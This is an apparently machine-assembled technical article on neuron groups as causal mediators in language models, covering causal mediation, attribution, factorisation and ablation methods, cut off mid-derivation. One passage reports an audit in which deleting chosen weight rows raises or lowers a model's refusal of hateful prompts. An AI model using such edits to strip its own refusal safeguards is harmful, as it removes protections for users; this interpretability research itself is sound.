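# Neuron groups as reused causal mediators of concepts in language models

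## What neuron groups and causal mediators are

A neuron group is a set of artificial neurons in a language model that researchers propose to treat as one working part. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Even a small one contains more than a hundred thousand neurons, most of which make little difference to a given prediction. When two inputs share a feature, such as a plural subject, the neurons that matter for one often matter for the other. This overlap may mean that the model has one working part for plural subjects and uses it whenever one appears. It may also come from words that the two inputs share, from neurons that are active on nearly everything, or from the common format of the test. To tell these explanations apart, researchers change activations inside the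 model and observe the effect on its output. Most such experiments are based on causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). For every token of the input the model carries along a vector of numbers, the residual stream. Attention blocks move information from one token's vector to another's, while the MLP works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, write the stream after layer $i$ as a running sum:

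$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. In its simplest form the MLP computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the token's residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, the matrices and the vectors $b$ are fixed by training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$. For neuron $j$ the formula shrinks to

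$$h_j = \sigma(u_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = h_j\,v_j$$

The vector $u_j$, a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, determines what the neuron reads, because the product $u_j \cdot x$ is large when the stream points along $u_j$. The vector $v_j$, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, determines what it writes. Both vectors are the same for every input, and only the activation $h_j$ varies. The neuron's contribution remains in the stream, so any later layer can read it. In Pythia-1b, a small open model often used in this research, $x$ has 2,048 numbers and $h$ has 8,192, for a total of 131,072 neurons across 16 layers. Meta's Llama models use a gated variant in which $h_j$ is the product of two readings of $x$, one of them passed through $\sigma$, but the writing step is the same.

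Some authors use "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply the word to a single output dimension of any component, and studies of GPT-2 have counted 768 to 1,600 neurons per layer, which is the width of the residual stream. The choice of definition affects the results. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the coordinates of $h$ instead of those of $m$. They suspect this is because the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate of $h$ separately, which encourages features to align with those coordinates during training, while nothing comparable happens to the coordinates of $m$.

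### Logits and two ways to measure a change

After the last layer the model turns the final token's vector into one score per vocabulary item. These scores are the logits, $y_t$, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_s e^{y_s}}$$

The logit margin is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen alternative. After "The key to the cabinet", with "is" correct and "are" as the alternative, the sum in the denominator cancels and the margin equals the logarithm of a probability ratio:

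$$y_{\text{is}} - y_{\text{are}} = \log\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}$$

In their October 2026 preprint *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues call the average of this quantity the agreement gap. They report a gap of 3.48 for the fully trained Pythia-1b on 192 held-out sentence pairs of this kind, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

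KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution before an intervention, $P$, with the distribution after it, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the intervention leaves the output distribution unchanged. It can disagree with the margin. In an invented example, "is" has probability 0.60 and "are" 0.03 before the intervention, and they have 0.20 and 0.01 afterwards, with all other tokens scaled up in proportion. The ratio of "is" to "are" is 20 in both cases, so the margin has not changed, but the KL divergence is about 0.41. The intervention has made a verb much less likely without changing the relative odds of singular and plural. Someone who looks only at the margin would conclude that the neurons have no effect, and someone who looks only at KL divergence could mistake them for neurons that control grammatical number.

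### How a group differs from a direction, a feature and a circuit

A neuron group is an unweighted list of neurons, in one layer or several. Its members in one layer together add $\sum_{j \in S} h_j v_j$ to the stream, where $S$ is the list. A single neuron is a group of size one, but a larger group can distinguish more cases. Two neurons that are each either on or off can distinguish four, which matters for a concept with many values. A concept here is a property that differently worded inputs can share and that can take different values, such as grammatical number (singular or plural) or country (France or Japan).

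A direction is a weighted sum of activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, write it as

$$d = \alpha h_i + \beta h_j + \dots + b$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed across inputs. These weights do not belong to the model; a researcher has to find them, usually by training something. Interventions differ accordingly. To replace a group of twenty neurons is to replace twenty numbers, whereas to replace the value along one direction within that group is to change a single weighted sum and leave the other nineteen dimensions as they were.

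An SAE feature is a direction that an auxiliary network has learned. The network, a sparse autoencoder, receives an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $g$ is again a nonlinearity. Its training forces it to rebuild $x$ from few nonzero entries of $f$, and each entry is a feature. The features are often easier for people to label than neurons are, but the reconstruction is imperfect and leaves an error term, part of the model's computation that no feature covers.

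Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation for one task, with individual units as nodes and causal influences as edges. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A circuit can also include attention heads, the sub-units of an attention block that carry information between tokens. Yao and colleagues describe a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b that accounts for most of the model's agreement behaviour. The 18 neurons alone, without the head or the connections, are a neuron group.

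A neuron seldom belongs to only one such group. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, and Mueller and colleagues give the example of one sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation back to connectionist work from 1986. Researchers disagree about how far single neurons can be interpreted despite this.

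The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are present at a time. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept gets a different pair, with every neuron serving three concepts. A single active concept is easy to identify from its pair. But when the concepts for neurons 1 and 2 and for neurons 3 and 4 occur together, all four neurons are on, just as they are when the concepts for neurons 1 and 3 and for neurons 2 and 4 occur together. If models work like this, unrelated concepts will routinely share neurons, and removing one concept's group will damage others.

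### Causal mediation on one pair of sentences

Changing "The key to the cabinet" to "The keys to the cabinet" changes a language model's probable next verb from "is" to "are". The change in the input can affect the output only through the model's internal activations. A causal mediator is an internal part of the model through which some of this effect passes. The practical question is how much of the effect passes through a given set of neurons $S$.

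Call the singular sentence $x$, the plural one $x'$, and let $m$ be the logit margin of "is" over "are". The experiment takes three runs of the model. The first, on $x$, gives the ordinary margin $m(x)$. The second, on $x'$, gives $m(x')$, and the researcher also records the activations $h_S(x')$ that the chosen neurons take there. In the last run the model processes $x$ again, but the researcher overwrites the neurons in $S$ with the recorded plural values, and everything downstream of them computes as usual. The total effect and the indirect effect through $S$ are then

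$$\mathrm{TE} = m(x') - m(x)$$

$$\mathrm{IE}_S = m\big(x;\; h_S \leftarrow h_S(x')\big) - m(x)$$

Suppose the margin is 3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural one, so the total effect is −6. If writing the plural values into $S$ during the singular sentence gives a margin of −1.5, the indirect effect is −4.5, and three quarters of the change passes through the group. Geiger and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*) call a set of activations a complete mediator when its indirect effect equals the total effect. They also define the direct effect, which bypasses $S$, as the margin for the plural sentence with $S$ held at its singular values, minus $m(x)$.

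Published formulas look more varied than the experiments behind them. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, and some older papers use a ratio of probabilities. Yao and colleagues divide the shift from the third run by the shift between the two sentences, or $\mathrm{IE}_S/\mathrm{TE}$, and call the result sufficiency. That name can be confusing, because elsewhere a group is sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when the researcher removes the other neurons. Arora and colleagues measure that property and call it faithfulness.

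The shares of an effect that pass through different groups also need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose two separate groups both encode that the subject is plural, and changing either is enough to flip the verb. Each group will have an indirect effect equal to the total effect, so the shares add up to 200 per cent. If instead the verb flips only when both groups change, each will have an indirect effect of zero. A large share therefore shows that a group can transmit the effect, but not that nothing else can.

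The choice of sentence pair matters as much as the choice of neurons. "Key" and "keys" differ in little besides number, so an effect that passes through $S$ almost certainly concerns number. If the second sentence began with "The dogs", the recorded activations would also reflect whatever distinguishes dogs from keys. Yao and colleagues used only single-token nouns, so every activation in one sentence has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

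### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a group of neurons can represent a concept is much older than language models. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that brain cells which repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections until activity in some of them is enough to set off the rest, forming what he called a cell assembly. The parallel with language models is loose, because neurons in the same MLP layer are not connected to each other and can cooperate only through their combined output. In the 1980s, connectionists took up distributed representation, in which many neurons take part in each concept and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Research on language models nonetheless mostly studied neurons one at a time. Sajjad and colleagues distinguished "focused neurons", which learn a concept alone, from "group neurons", which represent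 it in combination, and observed that finding group neurons by ablation (switching off neurons and watching the output) would mean trying every combination. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied it to agreement in GPT-2 and two other models, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, and *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) extended the method beyond English. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a 2023 survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter, still divided the field into neuron-level and layer-level explanations, with no category for groups.

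Finlayson and colleagues partly addressed the question of reuse by comparing which neurons matter most for different sentence structures. For each structure, they ranked neurons by indirect effect and took the top 5 per cent in every layer. In one of the upper layers of GPT-2 Medium, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of their top neurons. But the researchers intervened on each neuron alone and left interventions on sets of neurons to future work, so the overlap does not show that the shared neurons act as a unit.

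### Four claims in one

To say that a model reuses a neuron group for a concept is to make four claims at once:

1. Recruitment: the neurons are active, or have high attribution (an estimate, usually from gradients, of how much a neuron contributes to an output), on many inputs that express the concept.
2. Effect: changing the group's activations changes the output.
3. Content: the activations depend on the concept's value, and writing in the activations for another value moves the output to the answer for that value.
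4. Reuse: the group does the same work on inputs that have only the concept in common.

A neuron can respond to a concept without having any effect. For example, it may respond to every plural noun while no later layer uses what it writes, and a list of active neurons will still include it.

Neurons can also affect the output without encoding the concept, and this failure is harder to detect. For example, some neurons might mark a word as the subject of the sentence so that an attention head can find it, with the same activations for "key" and "keys". Removing them would reduce the margin from 3 to 0, just as if they had encoded number, but replacing their activations with the plural values would change nothing. Ablation alone cannot reveal this difference. Geiger and colleagues note that ablation studies aim to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not characterise how. Yao and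 colleagues guard against this mistake by using two interventions to measure the size of their circuit. They replace activations either with their average or with those of the opposite number, and count how many top-ranked neurons it takes before both interventions shift the agreement gap by at least half of the possible amount.

A neuron group can carry the right content but work for only one type of sentence. In GPT-2, Finlayson and colleagues found that the neurons' effects kept growing toward the upper layers when subject and verb were adjacent, but peaked earlier and fell to zero when even one word separated them. They interpreted this as two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement. A group that belonged to only one mechanism would pass every test on the sentence template used to find it. For this reason, Yao and colleagues, who found their circuit on sentences like "The key to the cabinet",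 also tested it on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and text from Wikipedia.

The claim of recruitment can also fail. Writing plural activations into the group on an unfamiliar sentence may change the verb from singular to plural, even though the group is nearly inactive when the model processes that sentence undisturbed and other neurons determine the verb's number. The intervention then shows that the group can affect the verb, although the model does not normally rely on it for that sentence.

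## Choosing which neurons belong to a group

Researchers cannot test every possible group of neurons, so they score neurons by some rule and keep the ones that score well. Different rules favour different neurons. Some use only activations, so they find neurons that respond to the concept, whether or not those neurons affect the output. Others work backwards from the output.

### Selectivity

A selectivity score measures how well a neuron's activation separates inputs that express a concept from inputs that do not. The researcher collects sentences of both kinds, runs the model on them and records the activations. A simple version of the score divides the difference between the two averages by the neuron's overall spread:

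$$s_j = \frac{\bar h_j(\text{with}) - \bar h_j(\text{without})}{\mathrm{sd}(h_j)}$$

Another version pairs each sentence that contains the concept with each sentence that doesn't, and computes the fraction of pairs in which the neuron is more active on the one with the concept. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Both versions take little compute. Neither requires a single correct next word, so both also work for concepts that lack one, such as "legal language".

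The choice of neurons depends heavily on which sentences without the concept are used for comparison. Comparing "keys" with "key" will mostly pick out neurons for grammatical number. If "keys" is compared with sentences about the weather, neurons for keys, locks and furniture will score just as well as those for number. Selectivity also works badly under superposition. In the earlier example, where pairs of four neurons represent six concepts, each neuron is active for three concepts. No single neuron is therefore very selective for any concept, although each pair identifies exactly one.

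Some neurons will also appear selective by chance. With five plural and five singular sentences, a neuron unrelated to number still has a 2 in 252 chance of separating the two sets perfectly in one direction or the other. Among the 131,072 neurons of Pythia-1b, that gives about a thousand false members, compared with one or two when there are ten sentences of each kind. Testing on a second set of sentences will remove most of these, but it will not remove neurons that respond to plurals and whose output no later layer uses.

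### Attribution

Attribution starts from a chosen output, usually a logit margin $m$. Measuring the indirect effect of each neuron on that output takes one run per neuron. A gradient approximates these effects, here with the sign reversed, for all neurons at once:

$$m(x) - m\big(x;\, h_j \leftarrow h_j(x')\big) \;\approx\; \Delta h_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}, \qquad \Delta h_j = h_j(x) - h_j(x')$$

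Here $x'$ is the sentence with the other value of the concept. If there is no such sentence, the reference value is zero and the score is activation times gradient.

The approximation fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the margin rises with a neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 2. Setting the neuron to zero would cost a full point of margin, but the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is the score. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over $n$ steps between the two activations:

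$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \Delta h_j \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}\right|_{h_j = h_j(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta h_j}$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the right answer. This requires one backward pass per step, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps.

Arora and colleagues then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input. In the example, the margin of 1 becomes 0.5 times the activation of 2, so the gradient is 0.5 and the score is again 1. In a Llama model, the constants are the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the nonlinear factor inside the MLP. With that last factor fixed, a gated neuron's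 activation is a product of two linear functions of $x$, so doubling $x$ quadruples it, and input times gradient is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product, which keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. These changes apply only to the scoring, and the chosen neurons were evaluated in the original model.

A single neuron's attribution score, like the indirect effect it approximates, can be zero when another neuron can perform the same function.

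### How few neurons agreement needs

Arora and colleagues tested these scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four sentence templates. For each template they scored neurons on 300 sentence pairs, took the top of the ranking and evaluated it on 40 new pairs. Their main measure, faithfulness, is

$$F(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(S)$ is the average margin when only the neurons in $S$ keep their activations and all the others take their average value over a dataset (mean ablation). In $m(\varnothing)$ every neuron takes its average. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1. The same formula applied to all neurons except $S$, which they call completeness, should give 0.

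With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect values on both measures, and according to the abstract, about 100 are enough to control the behaviour. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons. A neuron at two token positions counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Each template had its own ranking, so these figures show that a template needs few neurons, but not that different templates use the same ones.

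The paper mainly compared neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, because many researchers had assumed that neurons were too entangled to give small circuits. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits at the same faithfulness. With RelP, this difference disappeared, even though the SAE circuits could include the autoencoder's error term as an extra node. Experiments on Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B also found neurons competitive with SAE features. RelP's advantage over simpler scores is less clear for larger components. On a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLPs, its average error was 0.08, the same as for a method that uses a single ordinary gradient.

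Their second task asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues computed how much each neuron contributed to the summed logits of the five likeliest next tokens and kept those responsible for at least 0.5 per cent of the sum. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Using automatically generated descriptions, they picked 23 of these and sorted them into six sets: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each set's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling changed the top prediction for every set except "state", even though its six neurons had high attribution and fitting descriptions.

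Changing the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" set, in layer 23, was enough to switch the most likely answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the dataset's 50 questions. This result comes closest in the study to showing reuse, but all 50 questions have the same form, so the neuron could be tied to the question format as much as to the concept of a capital.

### A causal comparison of rankings

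Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods with each other. *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a July 2026 preprint from Lexsi Labs by Eswar, Seth and colleagues, compares attribution with rankings based on activations and weights. The ranked units are rows of weight matrices, in attention blocks as well as MLPs, and each is switched off by setting its weights to zero. In the two matrices that a gated MLP uses to read the residual stream, zeroing a row is equivalent to setting one neuron to zero on every input. The other rows do not correspond to neurons in the sense used here.

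A good ranking puts dispensable rows at the bottom, so deleting those rows should do little harm. The audit tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by deleting the lowest-ranked 30 per cent and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 98 with integrated gradients, 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation (the method from which RelP takes its halving rule) and about 140,000 with mean activation. Yet mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994, while relevance propagation was the least stable method in that comparison, at 0.913. Stability was therefore a poor guide to the quality of these rankings.

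They also looked for rows that matter for refusing harmful requests. They scored rows on 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and deleted those that favoured compliance with the harmful ones. Deleting the rows chosen by relevance propagation raised the share of hateful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused from 49 to about 81 per cent. Deleting equally many random rows in the same layers lowered it to 27 per cent on average, and deleting the rows with the highest mean activation lowered it to 12 per cent. Mean activation is cruder than selectivity because it does not compare inputs with and without the concept, so the audit does not show how well a contrastive activation score would do.

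The chosen rows were not purely about refusal, either. The edited models also refused 57 to 88 per cent of prompts that only sound harmful, up from 30 per cent before editing. The top 1 per cent of rows from the two attribution methods overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet both lists worked. An attribution method therefore finds one set of neurons that works, and there may be others.

### Factorisation

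Factorisation starts without a concept. The researcher looks for sets of neurons that rise and fall together over many tokens, and only afterwards works out what each set responds to. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF); the paper appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They arrange the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

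$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert A - ZY\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted combination of neurons. The entries of $Y$ give the strength of each feature on each token. They cannot be negative, so features can only add to one another, which tends to produce separate parts. $Z$ may have negative entries because activations can be negative. The algorithm keeps only the 1 per cent of entries with the largest absolute values in each column of $Z$, about 140 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. It alternates between solving for $Z$ with $Y$ fixed and updating $Y$ with $Z$ fixed.

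For example, three neurons might have activations (2, 2, 0), (0, 3, 3) and (2, 5, 3) on three tokens. Two features, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), can reproduce these activations. The first token's activations are twice the first feature, the second's are three times the second feature, and the third's are the sum of the first two tokens' activations. Neuron 2 belongs to both features, so a method that assigned each neuron to only one group could not represent them.

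Shafran and colleagues fitted 100 to 400 features per layer on only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o mini had written about 20 concepts. The same model described each feature from the tokens on which it was strongest, and then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that do not. For each set they averaged how closely the activations matched the feature and took the logarithm of the ratio:

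$$S_{CD} = \log\frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}$$

This score measures the selectivity of a whole group, and it was positive for more than three quarters of the features in most layers. A positive score is fairly easy to get, because the prompt for neutral sentences called for a completely unrelated topic.

For the causal test, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature as the model continued the text. GPT-4o mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. SNMF features did better than SAE features in every tested layer and often matched or beat a supervised direction, the difference between average activations on sentences with and without the concept. The absolute scores were low, with the combined rating in Llama averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 for the random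 starting values they used. They also compared SNMF with small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences, but note that this training was unstable with so little data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and says that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

The clearest evidence about groups comes from the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. The features for the seven days share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. A broader test on Llama 3.1 8B compared general features with the narrower features that make them up. On average, the general feature also promoted 46 per cent of the tokens that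 its narrower features promoted, against 5 per cent for randomly paired features. These experiments amplify neurons but never remove them, so they do not show that the model relies on these groups.

### Co-activation of learned features

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025; ACL 2026) groups SAE features instead of neurons. The features are directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Attention blocks and many MLP neurons contribute to them, so a group of features does not correspond to a list of neurons.

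For a single prompt, one method keeps the five most active features at each token in each layer. It links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9. It then drops every feature that is active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large body of text. Each set of features that remain linked forms a component. The correlation measures when features are active within one prompt, so two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent.

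The prompts ask for a fact about a country, a translation of a word or a transformed verb. The top components for China were identical in prompts about its capital and its currency. Setting the China features to zero changed the model's answer from Beijing to Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are also capitals. Deng and colleagues then suppressed one component, such as China, amplified another, such as Nigeria, and counted how often the model gave the answer for the new combination. These prompts were worded differently from the ones used to find the components.

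| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The last column gives results for the composition test. For example, with China and "capital" suppressed and Nigeria and "language" amplified, the model answers "English" to a question about the capital of China. For country facts, the same procedure using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation succeeded in 83, 83 and 75 per cent of cases, so the other features in the group contribute something. Two aspects of the method weaken the conclusion. The researchers chose the components for each concept by hand, partly by looking at which ones changed the answer in a sensible way. During the interventions, the model also ran on activations rebuilt by the SAEs, which are not identical to its own.

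### Why co-activation is not joint causal work

Factorisation and feature networks both assume that parts which are active together work together. An invented example with three neurons shows how relying on this assumption can lead to grouping neurons that don't work together and missing neurons that do. In the example, the margin of "are" over "is" equals three times neuron 2's activation minus three times neuron 3's, and neuron 1 has no effect.

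| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The key | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| The dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| The keys, with neurons 1 and 2 from "The key" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The keys, with neurons 2 and 3 from "The key" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are always active together, but neuron 1 has no causal effect, so co-activation is not sufficient for a joint causal effect. Neurons 2 and 3 are never active together, yet the verb changes fully from plural to singular only when both change, so co-activation is not necessary either. A correlation threshold of 0.9 would group neuron 1 with neuron 2 and leave out neuron 3. Using the absolute correlation would add neuron 3 but keep neuron 1. A selectivity score would also accept all three, since each separates singular from plural perfectly. Attribution correctly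 picks out neurons 2 and 3, with scores of 0, 3 and 3 for the three neurons on "The keys" when "The key" is the reference.

### Token position, layers and group size

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a researcher has to choose which tokens to measure. Averaging over a sentence can hide an important neuron, because an activation of 4 on one token out of eight and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a constant 0.5. In agreement sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues found that the highest-scoring neurons at the subject noun are mostly in the middle layers and encode whether it is singular or plural. The highest-scoring neurons at the last noun, just before the verb, are in the final layers and concern the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 19 is among the highest-scoring at the subject, the preposition and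 the last noun. Taking neurons only from the last position would have missed most of those that first encode the plural.

The choice of layers also limits which neurons a group can contain. Shafran and colleagues factorise one layer at a time, so each group lies within a single layer. Deng and colleagues link only neighbouring layers. Taking a fixed percentage from every layer, as Finlayson and colleagues did, includes neurons even from layers with no role in the task, whereas ranking all the model's neurons together can select mostly from a few layers. The spread across layers also depends on whether neurons or MLP outputs are scored. In Arora and colleagues' data, the top scores for MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while those for neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

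No method sets the size of a group automatically. Arora and colleagues plot faithfulness against size instead of choosing one. Shafran and colleagues compared groups of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of a layer's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest gave the best steering scores in all five layers they tested, but the margin was smaller than the typical difference between features, and in some layers the larger groups detected the concept better. Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of size and another setting for each case and reported the best one that kept the model usable. Hateful and criminal requests needed only 1 to 2 per cent of the rows. Legal and medical requests needed 5 to 15 per cent, and at about 10 per cent the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell to zero. Deleting random rows at that scale caused the same collapse, so a loss of general ability there does not indicate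 which rows were chosen.

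## Intervening on a group and choosing the controls

A high score only makes a set of neurons a candidate group. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change its activations and measure the output again. What they can conclude depends on the values they write in and on what they compare the result with. For a group $S$ and replacement values $r$, the margin drop is

$$\Delta(S) = m(x) - m(x;\, h_S \leftarrow r)$$

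Researchers often divide this drop by the original margin $m(x)$. At a relative drop of 1, the model scores the two answers equally, and above 1 it scores the wrong one higher.

### Five kinds of intervention

The formula for the indirect effect does not specify the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues list several options: the neuron's value on an input with a different answer, its average over many inputs, or zero. Amplification instead scales the neuron's own value.

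| Intervention | Value written into each neuron | What a change in the output indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The answer depends on the neuron being active at all |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set of inputs | The answer depends on how this activation departs from the average |
| Resampling | Its activation on another input | The answer depends on something that differs between the two inputs |
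| Patching | Its activation on an input where the concept has a known different value | The activation carries the concept's value, if the output moves to the matching answer |
| Amplification | Its own activation times a constant above 1 | A stronger signal from the neuron can move the output |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference between ablation and patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt reflect the English language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a group will change the output if the group matters for any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark alone, and patching from the Italian version of the sentence tests for the language. Patching is narrower, so it also misses more neurons,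 because it cannot detect those that behave the same way on both prompts. For example, if the prompts ask which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, patching from one to the other will not find neurons that make the answer a country.

The reference set similarly affects mean ablation. Suppose a neuron is highly active on every quiz question and silent on ordinary prose. Replacing its activation on a quiz question with its average over quiz questions leaves it almost unchanged, whereas using its average over prose switches it off.

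Researchers have no agreed standard for removing a component. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some projects replaced activations with zeros, others used averages, and others used activations from another input, arguing that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that can actually occur. The choice can change the size of the resulting group. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation damaged the model more than mean ablation, so maintaining performance required keeping more attention heads and MLPs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the replacement that does the least damage and treating only the remaining damage as a sign of the component's importance.

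### Necessity and sufficiency

A group is necessary if the output changes when a researcher removes it. It is sufficient if the output stays the same when the researcher keeps the group and removes the other neurons in the tested layers. Arora and colleagues measure necessity with a completeness score and sufficiency with a faithfulness score. A group can have one property without the other, as two invented models with neuron groups A and B show. In the first, the margin is 3 if both groups are intact and 0 otherwise, so each group is necessary but not sufficient. In the second, the margin is 3 if either group is intact, so each group is sufficient but not necessary.

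| Model | Intact | A removed | Only A kept | Group A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both groups | 3 | 0 | 0 | necessary but not sufficient |
| Needs either group | 3 | 3 | 3 | sufficient but not necessary |

Someone who only removes groups one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the second model, and would conclude the same about the first model by only keeping groups one at a time.

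Heimersheim and Nanda use the word "sufficient" for a different test, which is easier to pass: the researcher starts from a prompt that produces the wrong answer and restores some activations from the prompt that produces the right one. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If the researcher starts from a prompt of random words and restores only the neuron's activation, the model will answer "Prize". The restored activation already includes the head's contribution, so the head looks dispensable even though the model needs it on the original prompt. A group in a late layer can pass the restoration test for the same reason.

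For a final check of a proposed circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to respond to. The researcher then overwrites all the components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour persists. This matches the stricter sense of sufficiency used here, as long as the test covers all the layers that could contribute. A group of neurons can be sufficient within two layers even when attention heads and other layers that the researcher left intact produce much of the behaviour.

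### Support without content

A group can be necessary without carrying the concept's value, like the neurons that only mark a word as the subject. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 2.5 on every input of a task and typically varies by about 0.12 between inputs, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the margin. Zeroing the neuron lowers the margin by $2.5 \times 0.4 = 1.0$, while resampling it changes the margin by only about $0.12 \times 0.4 \approx 0.05$. The neuron supports the answer, but its activation carries almost no information about which input the model is processing.

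To see why the two interventions disagree, split the activation into its average over the task and a deviation that depends on the input, $h(x) = \mu + \varepsilon(x)$, and let $w$ be the effect of one unit on the margin. Then

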